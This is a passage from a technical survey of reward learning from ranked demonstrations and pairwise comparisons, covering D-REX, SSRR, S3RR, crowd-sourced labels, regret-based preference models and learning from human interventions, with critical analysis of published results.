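3. Rank the runs by noise level, so that every run with less noise counts as better than every run with more. Treat runs at the same level as equal.
4. Run T-REX on the ranked runs, which means training a reward network on snippets and then optimizing a policy for the learned reward.

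Brown and colleagues used five noise levels between 0.02 and 1 for the Atari games, with 20 runs at each level, and 20 levels for the simulated robots, with five runs at each. Both give 100 ranked runs. The Atari runs form 4,000 pairs in which the two runs have different noise levels. For the robots, they left out training pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable.

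The ranking tells the learner which features matter. If something becomes more common as noise increases, it is probably bad. If it becomes less common it is probably good, and if it is equally common at every level it probably doesn't matter. Suppose noise has the following effect on a clone of the delivery robot's operator:

| Noise level | Average deliveries | Average collisions | Average return |
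|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.33 | -0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | -2 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | -4 |

With w₁ as the reward per delivery and w₂ as the reward per collision, the ranking requires 3w₁ - 0.67w₂ > 0 and w₁ - 3w₂ > 0. The saboteur's reward violates both. Route A has four more deliveries and three fewer collisions than the best demonstration, so their total rewards differ by 4w₁ - 3w₂. This is about 1.08 times the first expression plus 0.76 times the second, so it is positive whenever both of them are. Any reward that fits the ranking, which was produced without human judgment, must therefore put route A above the best demonstration.

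### What D-REX achieved

The scores below are true returns from the same experiments as the clones' scores. For D-REX and GAIL, Brown and colleagues again reported the best of three random seeds. The last column gives scores for a PPO program that they trained with a reward of 1 for every time step and tested only on the Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | D-REX's standard deviation | GAIL | Constant reward |
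|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 1,574.2 | 2,700.2 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | 96.1 | 85.2 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 | 2,221.9 | 1,778.0 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59.0 | 94.7 | 16.5 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134.0 | 247.9 | 88.4 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 14.0 | -9.5 | 9.8 | -3.4 | -5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850.0 | 22,543.8 | 7,434.1 | 737.5 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720.0 | 801.0 | 4.4 | 554.0 | 1 |
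| Space Invaders | 930.0 | 1,122.5 | 501.2 | 364.8 | 624.0 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where it did worse than the plain clone. In five of the seven Atari games, even the worst D-REX run beat the best demonstration, so a few lucky runs can't explain those results. The evidence is weaker for Space Invaders, where D-REX's lead over the best demonstration is small compared with the variation between its runs. The Q*bert score relies on a loophole in the game.

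The HalfCheetah result is the most encouraging, because the clone had scored below zero. A clone can be much worse than its demonstrator and still produce a useful ranking, as long as adding noise makes it even worse. These scores don't show whether a ranking by noise is as good as a ranking by true returns, because the T-REX and D-REX studies used different demonstrations.

GAIL, which uses no rankings, did better than D-REX on Hopper. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) later suggested a possible reason in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*. If an attempt ends when the robot falls, its return depends almost entirely on how long it lasts, so any constant positive reward correlates almost perfectly with the true one. They argue that a robot trained with such a reward would learn to hop forward, because Hopper can neither stand still nor hop backward.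 They switched off this early ending in their own experiments.

### How much of this came from the ranking?

Brown and colleagues included the constant reward because they were similarly concerned about the Atari games. D-REX, like T-REX, converts every predicted reward to a positive number, so a policy can gain reward just by staying alive. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, policies trained on the constant reward also beat the best demonstration, without using any demonstrations. The constant reward accounts for about two thirds of D-REX's lead over the best demonstration in Beam Rider and three quarters in Q*bert.

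Enduro and Seaquest seem to give the clearest evidence that D-REX learned more than this. In both games a player can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing, and the constant reward led to scores of 0 and 1. But Brown and colleagues helped D-REX avoid this problem by adding four 500-step recordings for each Atari game in which the player did nothing, and ranking them below everything else. Without these recordings, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it.

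The constant reward didn't use any such recordings, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the recordings from that of the noise. Learning that inactivity is bad may be what got the policy to play Enduro at all, though that alone wouldn't be enough to play it well. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings add some domain knowledge and that doing nothing might be the best choice in very risky tasks.

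D-REX therefore removes the need to judge individual attempts, but a person still had to make one general judgment about the games. As with T-REX, somebody also had to decide which parts of the screen to hide.

### Does more noise always make a policy worse?

Suppose random actions make the delivery robot shuffle near its starting point, where it delivers nothing and hits nobody. Its return is then 0, which is better than the operator's average of -0.17, but D-REX would still rank the random runs last. This ranking requires 4w₁ + 4.33w₂ > 0, which the true weights of 0.5 and -0.5 don't satisfy, so more data of this kind would not recover the true reward.

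D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behavior and that adding noise to the clone moves its performance steadily toward the random level. Brown and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the second part. Suppose each state has exactly one best action out of m, the clone picks it with the same probability b in every state, and the states are independent of each other. At noise level ε, the probability of a wrong action is

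(1 - b)(1 - ε) + ε(m - 1)/m

If m is large, this is approximately 1 - b(1 - ε). With b = 0.6, a run of 100 steps contains about 40 wrong actions without noise, 70 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. In long runs the actual number will usually be close to these averages.

The exact formula shows that noise increases the number of wrong actions only if the clone chooses better than chance (b > 1/m), so the argument fails when it doesn't. For example, an operator who takes the good turn at a two-way junction only 30% of the time would take it 50% of the time by choosing at random.

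The number of wrong actions also isn't the same as the return, since one wrong turn can ruin a delivery while ten others may make no difference. Brown and colleagues try to account for compounding errors with a corollary based on Ross and Bagnell's bound. The corollary limits the noisy clone's extra cost over the optimal policy to T²(1 - b(1 - ε)), where T is the number of steps.

This upper limit rises with noise, but the loss itself could stay flat or even fall. The limit is also too loose to be informative here. With T = 100 and b = 0.6, it is 4,000 even without noise, but a run with a cost of at most 1 per step can't lose more than 100. The corollary therefore doesn't prove that performance declines steadily.

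The experimental evidence is better. Brown and colleagues measured the clones' true returns at each noise level and found that the average return fell almost steadily to that of a random policy as noise increased. Individual pairs can still be mislabeled because the returns of single runs vary. Someone using D-REX on a new task could not repeat this check.

### Using the size of the noise gaps

Even if the order is right, D-REX ignores how far apart the noise levels are. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% produce the same labels as 0%, 1% and 100%, although a policy with 1% noise should perform almost as well as one with none. Chen and colleagues prove a simple result about this. Take three runs with learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, from least noise to most, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The part of the ranking loss that depends on r₂ is

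log(1 + exp(r₂ - r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ - r₂))

Moving r₂ lowers one term and raises the other, and their sum is smallest when the two gaps are equal. The loss therefore pulls r₂ to the midpoint of r₁ and r₃, whatever the middle noise level was.

Human judges disagree more when two runs have similar returns, so their disagreement helps show how large the gap is. Labels based on noise always agree, so they don't provide this information. However, the theorem assumes the three returns can vary independently, while a reward network computes them from rewards for individual states. Runs with 0% and 1% noise visit nearly the same states, so the network can't easily give them very different returns.

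Chen and colleagues then measured how performance actually declines in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. They found that a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, described it well:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(-k(η - x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, and the other four letters set the curve's height, steepness and position. The average R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX's loss implies. This comparison favors the sigmoid because the Atari curves had only five noise levels, and a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit five points closely even if the underlying relationship is different. The policies were also fully trained, whereas D-REX adds noise to clones of mediocre demonstrators.

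Their own method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), replaces the ranking with numerical targets:

1. Run AIRL, a relative of GAIL that produces a reward function as well as a policy, on the demonstrations.
2. Add noise to the AIRL policy at many levels and score each run with the AIRL reward.
3. Fit a sigmoid to these scores as a function of the noise level.
4. Train a new reward network so that the total reward of each run matches the sigmoid's value at that run's noise level.
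5. Optimize a policy for the new reward.

The AIRL reward is a rough estimate, because AIRL trains it mainly to distinguish the demonstrations from the current policy's behavior. Fitting a smooth curve removes some of the errors. Chen and colleagues also developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during AIRL training so that the reward function is trained on a wider range of behavior.

The SSRR paper compares SSRR with D-REX by measuring the correlation between learned and true returns, but its text gives two different sets of figures for D-REX. The introduction gives 0.854 for HalfCheetah, 0.797 for Hopper and 0.621 for Ant, while the results section gives 0.845, -0.023 and 0.621. The results table supports the second set. The 0.797 belongs to a variant that applied D-REX's loss to runs from AIRL instead of a clone. The abstract's figure of about 0.75 for earlier work therefore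 makes the original D-REX look better than it did in these experiments, where its correlation averaged only 0.48.

The same table makes it possible to separate the effect of the new loss from that of the new data:

| Robot | D-REX's loss, cloned runs | SSRR's loss, cloned runs | D-REX's loss, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR's loss, Noisy-AIRL runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
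| Hopper | -0.023 | -0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The new loss made hardly any difference with cloned runs. On Hopper, nearly all the improvement came from the better runs, whichever loss Chen and colleagues used. On Ant, the better runs helped only with the new loss. The criticism of D-REX's loss is therefore correct in principle, but the quality of the policy that noise is added to seems to matter at least as much.

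Policies trained on SSRR's reward outscored those trained on D-REX's on HalfCheetah (2,853 to 1,619), Hopper (3,298 to 1,574) and Ant (3,944 to 2,185). Both methods beat the best demonstrations on all three robots, which scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice that again depends on knowing the true reward.

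### A table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues also taught a Sawyer robot arm to hit a topspin shot in table tennis. They guided the arm by hand through five demonstrations, which were slow, had little spin and barely cleared the net. Because they controlled the speed of the arm's joints, they couldn't replace its commands with completely random ones. Instead, they added smooth disturbances at nine levels, and performance fell from the lowest level to the highest.

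The robot's successful shots were 32% faster than the demonstrations, averaging 162 pixels per second in the video recordings compared with 123. The paper also reports 40% more topspin, which it measures by the ball's downward acceleration, but that acceleration rose only 14%, from 319 to 364. Gravity and air resistance also contribute to it. If they accounted for about 208 of the 319, the part due to spin would have risen by 40%, but the paper doesn't explain how the 40% was calculated.

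The comparison uses ten successful shots by the robot and leaves out its misses. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for the AIRL policy. These results show that ranking by disturbance can work on a physical robot, although the demonstrators were the researchers and five demonstrations are a small sample.

### Other ways of making a policy worse

The following year, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, the same researchers (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) pointed out two weaknesses of random noise. Noise has little effect at unimportant moments, such as when the robot is standing idle. Behavior can also be worse than random. A HalfCheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is. It would earn less by running backward, but noise alone is unlikely to make it do so.

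Their alternative, S3RR, trains several AIRL policies under increasingly poor conditions. One version uses progressively fewer demonstrations, another uses smaller networks, and a third uses stronger regularization, which penalizes large network weights. The rest of the procedure follows SSRR. The table gives the correlation with true returns, averaged over five trials, and the score of a policy trained on the best of the learned rewards.

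| Source of bad runs | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah score | Ant correlation | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Stronger regularization | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

With stronger regularization, HalfCheetah reached 644% of the best demonstration's score, which was 1,246. On Ant, all three versions reached only 61% of the best demonstration's 1,559. The SSRR scores come from the earlier paper, which used different demonstrations. A high correlation did not guarantee success, since with fewer demonstrations the correlation was at least 0.936 on both robots, but neither policy beat the best demonstration.

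The regularized Ant policies also violated the basic assumption that stronger regularization makes a policy worse. The policy with a regularization strength of 10 acted randomly, but the one with a strength of 100 performed well. S3RR ranked the better policy lower, so some of its labels were backward. Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary and doubt that any single way of degrading a policy suits every task.

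### Watching a learner improve

People usually get better at a task with practice, so the order of their attempts can serve as a ranking. Brown and colleagues tried this with T-REX, ranking a learning program's attempts by when it made them. They reported that T-REX could infer the program's objective even though the program improved unevenly. The program was trained on the true reward, so the order in time was probably close to the true order. With a human learner, anything else that changes during practice could mislead the network. If the corridors empty toward evening, for example, the later delivery runs will show fewer people, and the network may learn to reward empty corridors.

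*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is a theoretical study of what an observer can infer from watching a learner. The learner receives rewards and adjusts its behavior, but the observer sees only the states and actions. The results depend on how the learner learns.

In the first model, the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero over time. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer can then simply estimate the reward as 1 for the learner's latest action and 0 for all others. An observer who acts on this estimate copies the learner one step late, so its total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's. A similar estimate works with many states.

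This guarantee is enough to match the learner but not to surpass it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the reward from a no-regret learner. Suppose a learner takes the first action at every step. It has no regret if that action has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, but it also has no regret if all actions are equally good. The observer can't tell these cases apart, however long it watches. The example is weaker evidence against time-based rankings, because a learner that never changes offers no improvement to rank. But the same ambiguity remains for any actions that an improving learner never tries.

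The second model gives more positive results. The learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β · estimated reward), and its estimates converge to the true rewards. It keeps trying every action occasionally, so an observer can infer the rewards from how often it takes each action. If β is 1 and the learner turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, the observer estimates that the reward for turning left is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the total error in the learner's estimates grows in proportion to √T over T steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error per step approaches zero.

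An observer with the correct reward could outperform this learner by always taking the best action, as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. But the observer must know β, because with β = 2 the same turns would imply a lead of only 0.42. The guarantee holds only after the learner has tried every action, and it weakens if some actions are rare.

The method also counts early and late actions equally, so it doesn't directly use the learner's improvement. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why time-based rankings worked with T-REX. The paper contains no experiments. Two other guarantees for this model, based on how well the estimated reward reproduces the learner's final behavior or its best action, are still conjectures.

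### Working out who is skilled

Some demonstrators are usually better than others, so recordings from several of them are another possible source of rankings. Pan and colleagues estimate these differences from the recordings and the demonstrators' identities. They model each demonstrator's data as a mixture of actions from the same two policies, one good and one poor, with only the proportions varying between demonstrators.

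Suppose 90% of one demonstrator's actions are good, 10% of another's are good, and each supplies half of the recordings. A good action then comes from the first demonstrator nine times out of ten. The method trains a network to predict which demonstrator an action came from and converts the prediction into the probability that the action is good. It then re-estimates each demonstrator's share of good actions and repeats the process.

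As with the saboteur, the recordings would look exactly the same if the first operator were the bad one and the labels "good" and "poor" were swapped. Pan and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by asking an expert to check the labels of five state-action pairs, although a single query worked about as well in their tests. The method therefore still needs a judge, but only to decide which of the two labelings is correct.

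They tested it with six simulated demonstrators, whose data mixed actions from a fully trained program with actions from an early version of the same program. The fully trained program's share of the actions ranged from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in the other. The table shows average returns.

| Robot | Poor policy | Good policy | Data average, 10–90% good | Learned policy, 10–90% good | Data average, 5–15% good | Learned policy, 5–15% good |
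|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 4,016 | 6,085 | 1,816 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 9,989 | 8,751 | 5,222 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 191 | 305 | 71 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 3,097 | 3,959 | 1,063 | 2,962 |

The learned policy beat the average of the data in seven of the eight cases. When all the demonstrators were poor, it also beat the best of them on every robot, if we estimate that demonstrator's return as 15% of the good policy's plus 85% of the poor one's. The method overestimated the share of good actions in this test, but its average estimates still put the six demonstrators in the right order.

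The learned policy never matched the good policy whose actions were already in the data. The method separates good behavior from bad, whereas T-REX and D-REX are meant to produce behavior better than any in the recordings. Pan and colleagues also set the share of the data that the method treats as good to the true average share, which a user might not know. On Ant with poor demonstrators, raising this setting from the correct 10% to 20% lowered the score from 5,932 to 1,757.

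## How accurate must human comparisons be, and when should they be collected?

People put some pairs in the wrong order, as do rankings by noise or by time. Brown and colleagues tested how many such mistakes T-REX could tolerate, using the first stage of the Hopper task. They randomly swapped neighboring demonstrations in the true ranking and measured the share of all pairs that were backward. Over nine runs at each error level, performance held up fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were wrong.

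Nine demonstrations form 36 pairs, so a 15% error rate means only about five wrong pairs. At this rate, swapping neighbors in the ranking mostly misorders demonstrations of similar quality, whereas a careless judge might rank the worst demonstration above the best. GAIL also beat the Hopper demonstrations without any ranking, so ranking mistakes may matter less on this task than on others.

Ranking the attempts by time introduces naturally occurring mistakes. These did little harm on HalfCheetah, where T-REX covered distances of 51.4, 54.9 and 154.7 at the three stages, compared with 46.9, 61.6 and 143.4 with the true ranking. On Hopper, performance was about 30% worse at stages 1 and 3 but slightly better at stage 2.

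### Rankings by crowd workers

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read a short description of a game's goal, watched two of the 12 demonstrations side by side, and chose the better one or "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one as the label. They dropped pairs that ended in a tie or in "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs.

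| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, workers' labels | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | -6 | -13.0 | -2.0 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |
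| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |

With the workers' labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, again counting the best of three random seeds. It failed in Hero with the true ranking too, so that failure can't be blamed on the workers. The paper's main text gives the labels' accuracy as 63% to 88%, but that range leaves out Enduro.

Label accuracy alone hardly explains why T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider and failed in Enduro. The percentages work out to 34 correct labels in both games, with 20 wrong ones in Beam Rider and 24 in Enduro. T-REX's built-in bonus for staying alive may be a better explanation. In the D-REX study, agents trained on a constant reward scored thousands of points in Beam Rider and none in Enduro. T-REX could therefore score well in Beam Rider even with a nearly useless ranking, so that result is poor evidence that 63% accuracy is enough.

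The same caution applies to Q*bert, where the constant reward scored over 17,000. The results for Breakout and Space Invaders are more convincing because T-REX scored far above the constant reward, which scored 68.9 and 624 respectively. These two games also had the most accurate labels.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

If a judge of the delivery robot answers at random 10% of the time, the probability that the judge prefers the third demonstration to the second falls from 0.82 to 0.79, and the probability that the judge prefers the third to the first falls from 0.97 to 0.92. Both are still well above one half, so a learner with enough judgments will get the order right. It will also get the order right if the judge reverses each answer with a fixed probability below one half.

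Random mistakes still make each label less informative. The number of independent labels needed to distinguish a judge's signal from coin tosses grows roughly as 1/(2p - 1)², where p is the probability that a label is right, so it takes almost nine times as many labels at 63% accuracy as at 88%. A ranking of 12 attempts provides at most 66 labels, which limits how much noise it can average out.

Christiano and colleagues compared labels from human judges with labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. In most of their Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. On simulated robot tasks, human labels were usually between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient.

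Random mistakes can also distort the Bradley-Terry fit. With β = 1 and a lead of 10, the model predicts about one mistake in 22,000 judgments, but a judge whose attention sometimes lapses will make more. One such mistake adds 10 to the training loss, about as much as 14 pairs to which the network gives even odds. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 5%, so no single label can add more than about 3 to the loss.

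None of this helps if judges make the same mistake. If all the judges watch a video in which collisions are hard to see, they will compare the routes by deliveries alone and rank route B above the third demonstration. Adding more judges will only increase the probability that the learner assigns to collisions not mattering.

Both kinds of mistake appear in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a study of nine games. The human judges mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Adding random mistakes at these rates to otherwise perfect labels hardly reduced performance in most games, but it did reduce performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

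Human labels led to clearly worse scores than perfect ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, though each human result comes from a single run. In Breakout and Pong, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the resulting reward sometimes favored dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. The judges consistently rewarded something other than the score rather than making careless mistakes, so more labels of the same kind would not have corrected the problem.

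### What does a choice between two clips express?

A Pong player who keeps hitting the ball has a better chance of scoring later, and the judges may have been counting this when they rated how well the player was doing. T-REX and Christiano and colleagues, however, apply the Bradley-Terry model to short segments on the assumption that judges compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment.

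Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, meaning how far a segment's choices fall short of the best available. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

V*(start) - [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V*(s) is the highest return that a policy could still earn from state s. The probability of preferring one segment to another follows the same formula as before, with the partial return replaced by minus the regret.

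Two short clips of the delivery robot show the difference:

- In the first clip, the robot could still earn 5 at the start. It makes a delivery, worth 0.5, and drives into a crowded corridor from which it can earn at most 2 more. Its regret is 5 - (0.5 + 2) = 2.5.
- In the second clip, the robot starts in the crowded corridor and can earn at most 2. It leaves by the best available path, which costs one unavoidable collision, and can then earn 2.5. Its regret is 2 - (-0.5 + 2.5) = 0.

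The first clip has the higher partial return, so with β = 1 the partial return model gives a 73% chance that a judge prefers it. The regret model gives a 92% chance that the judge prefers the second clip. Knox and colleagues use a similar example, in which one car is speeding toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape.

When results depend on luck, the regret model sums the expected return that each choice gave up. Buying a winning lottery ticket still counts as a mistake, even though its partial return is high. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

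The two models agree if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and have outcomes that don't depend on chance. A judge who ranks the delivery robot's complete attempts can therefore ignore the difference between the models if every attempt starts in the same place. The difference matters for clips of a second or two, which usually start in different situations and end before the robot's actions have had their full effect.

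Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Comparisons based on partial return can fail to do this, for example when the judge never makes random mistakes or when each segment is a single step. In a grid world, their regret model also predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model did, and it led to policies that served their preferences better. A simple grid favors the regret model, however, because people can easily see the best route.

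The regret model assumes that judges can recognize the best choice, which is less likely when they know little about the task. This matters when the demonstrator is mediocre. A person who can't drive route A can still count deliveries and collisions, but to judge regret they need some idea of what a better driver could have achieved from the same position.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why methods built on partial return work so well even if people judge by regret. In that case, the network learns an estimate of the optimal advantage A*(s, a), which is the expected return of taking action a in state s minus that of taking the best action. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

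Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because a policy can never earn more than zero in total and earns zero only by always choosing a best action. It also makes learning easier, because the immediate reward shows which action is best. The learner could skip reinforcement learning and pick the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state.

Estimation errors can cause problems if the highest estimate in some state is not zero. Suppose the delivery robot wrongly earns 0.01 for each circuit of the lobby. With no time limit or discounting, it earns more by circling forever than by making any delivery. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on the highest total reward of any loop, a segment that ends in the state where it began. Their experiments used artificial judges who followed the regret model, so the results show what happens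 if people judge by regret but add no evidence that they do.

The two Atari studies fit this account, although neither tested it. Christiano and colleagues report that human judges of the racing game Enduro rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, and that their labels led to a better policy than reinforcement learning with the true score. In Ibarz and colleagues' study, judges preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but the policy trained on the resulting rewards got stuck in fruitless repetition. Rewarding progress can guide a learner toward a goal, but it can also lead the learner to repeat the rewarded steps without reaching the goal.

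### Judging the learner's own attempts

T-REX collects all its comparisons before the policy starts training. Christiano and colleagues instead collect them while it trains, with three processes running at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the policy's recent behavior and shows them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
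3. The reward network trains on all the answers so far, and the policy continues with the updated reward.

The first clips come from an untrained policy that acts at random. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward behavior with a slightly higher predicted reward, and the judge soon compares clips of that behavior. The reward network therefore has to extrapolate only from the behavior already judged to whatever the policy does before the next comparisons arrive. A network trained once on a fixed ranking gets no new comparisons, so it has to score all the behavior between the demonstrations and the final policy from that ranking alone.

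With a fixed ranking, training would end with a mistaken reward that sends the delivery robot down route B. If a judge could compare route B with the third demonstration during training, they would prefer the demonstration with probability 0.97, and this one answer would rule out the mistaken reward.

With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. With 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, the results were more mixed. These experiments required no demonstrations and took 30 minutes to five hours of the judges' time, at three to five seconds per comparison. Using 900 comparisons, the researchers taught the one-legged Hopper to do backflips in less than an hour.

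"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" includes a test in which all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. The learned reward then captured only part of the true one. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the same volley could repeat forever. This tests T-REX only indirectly, because clips from the beginning of training are all poor, while T-REX's demonstrations range from very poor to moderately good.

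In a stricter test, Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from their most successful runs, which had trained on thousands of comparisons collected throughout learning, and used them unchanged to train new policies from scratch. Scores did not improve significantly in any game, and they fell sharply in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye while the predicted reward rose. A reward network that had worked for one policy could fail for another that took a different path. When comparisons were collected throughout training, scores sometimes dropped for a while, but new labels then corrected the reward.

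Collecting comparisons this way requires a judge throughout training, much as DAgger requires a demonstrator. The judge also can't reward good behavior that the policy never produces. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must complete a long sequence of steps before scoring, policies trained from comparisons alone made no progress.

### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate an expert game tester, then improved it using comparisons between clips of the policy's own play. With about 1,000 comparisons, this method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. A program supplied those comparisons using the true score, while the tests with human judges used at least 3,400 comparisons.

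Some runs also used automatically generated labels, which paired early clips of the policy with clips of the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better. These labels helped in the three games that are hardest to explore. They hurt in Breakout because the demonstrator had not used the game's best strategy, which is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall.

It is easier to outperform a policy that imitates the demonstrator than to outperform the demonstrator. The table shows average scores for policies trained with 6,800 comparisons plus the automatic labels, and for policies trained by the same algorithm with the true reward.

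| Game | Best demonstration | With comparisons | With the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

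With comparisons, the policy beat the best demonstration in Enduro and Pong, and narrowly in Breakout. Training with the true reward added only Hero to this list, so the learning algorithm was often a bigger obstacle than the learned reward. The algorithm pulled the policy toward the demonstrator's actions throughout training. Phasing out this pull improved the score in Enduro, where the demonstrator was relatively weak, but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

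### Does T-REX really need fewer comparisons?

Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons per game with 3,400 in the study by Ibarz and colleagues. But the scores they quote from that study are the ones in the table above, so the correct figure is 6,800 plus the automatic labels. The gap is larger than they claim, though several other differences between the studies make it hard to interpret.

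The most important difference is the quality of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues estimate that those in the earlier study were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. T-REX's demonstrators were therefore much easier to beat, but the two methods' absolute scores were about even. Of the seven games both studies used, T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong. The studies also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and T-REX's scores are the best of three seeds.

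The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of human effort. Ibarz and colleagues' judges made about 750 comparisons an hour between 1.7-second clips, so 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. T-REX uses comparisons between whole games, which can last much longer. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame watched.

None of these studies compares the two approaches using the same demonstrations, learning algorithm and hours of human attention. T-REX does need far fewer human answers, and nobody has to judge behavior during training, but this also means that nobody corrects the reward when the policy reaches something new.

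### Interventions as comparisons

A supervisor who takes the controls from a robot also makes a comparison, because the intervention implies that the supervisor's action is better than the robot's. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) turns each intervention into several comparisons. Before the robot acts, the supervisor sees a model's prediction of where the robot's action would lead over the next ten steps (one second), and takes over if the path looks dangerous.

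The method then records that the supervisor's action is better than the robot's, both in the current state and in the next L states on the predicted path. It trains the policy directly on these pairs, without a reward function, by minimizing

-log σ(β·log π(a⁺|s) - β·log π(a⁻|s))

where a⁺ is the supervisor's action, a⁻ is the robot's and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Here β is a setting of the training method. A second term is ordinary behavior cloning on the supervisor's actions.

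The labels for predicted states are guesses, since the supervisor chose the action for the current state and might choose a different one half a second later. A larger L covers more of the dangerous states the robot might reach but makes more labels wrong. In a driving simulator, success rose as L increased from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at higher values, so better coverage outweighed the inaccurate labels only at first.

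With a human supervisor, the policy completed 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps of training, about 2,900 of them under human control. The next best method completed 46%, and the human drivers completed 95%. With trained programs as supervisors, the policy came closer to matching them, reaching 80% against the supervisor's 83% in driving, 80% against 84% in wiping a table, and 51% against 60% in fitting a nut. All these tests were in simulation.

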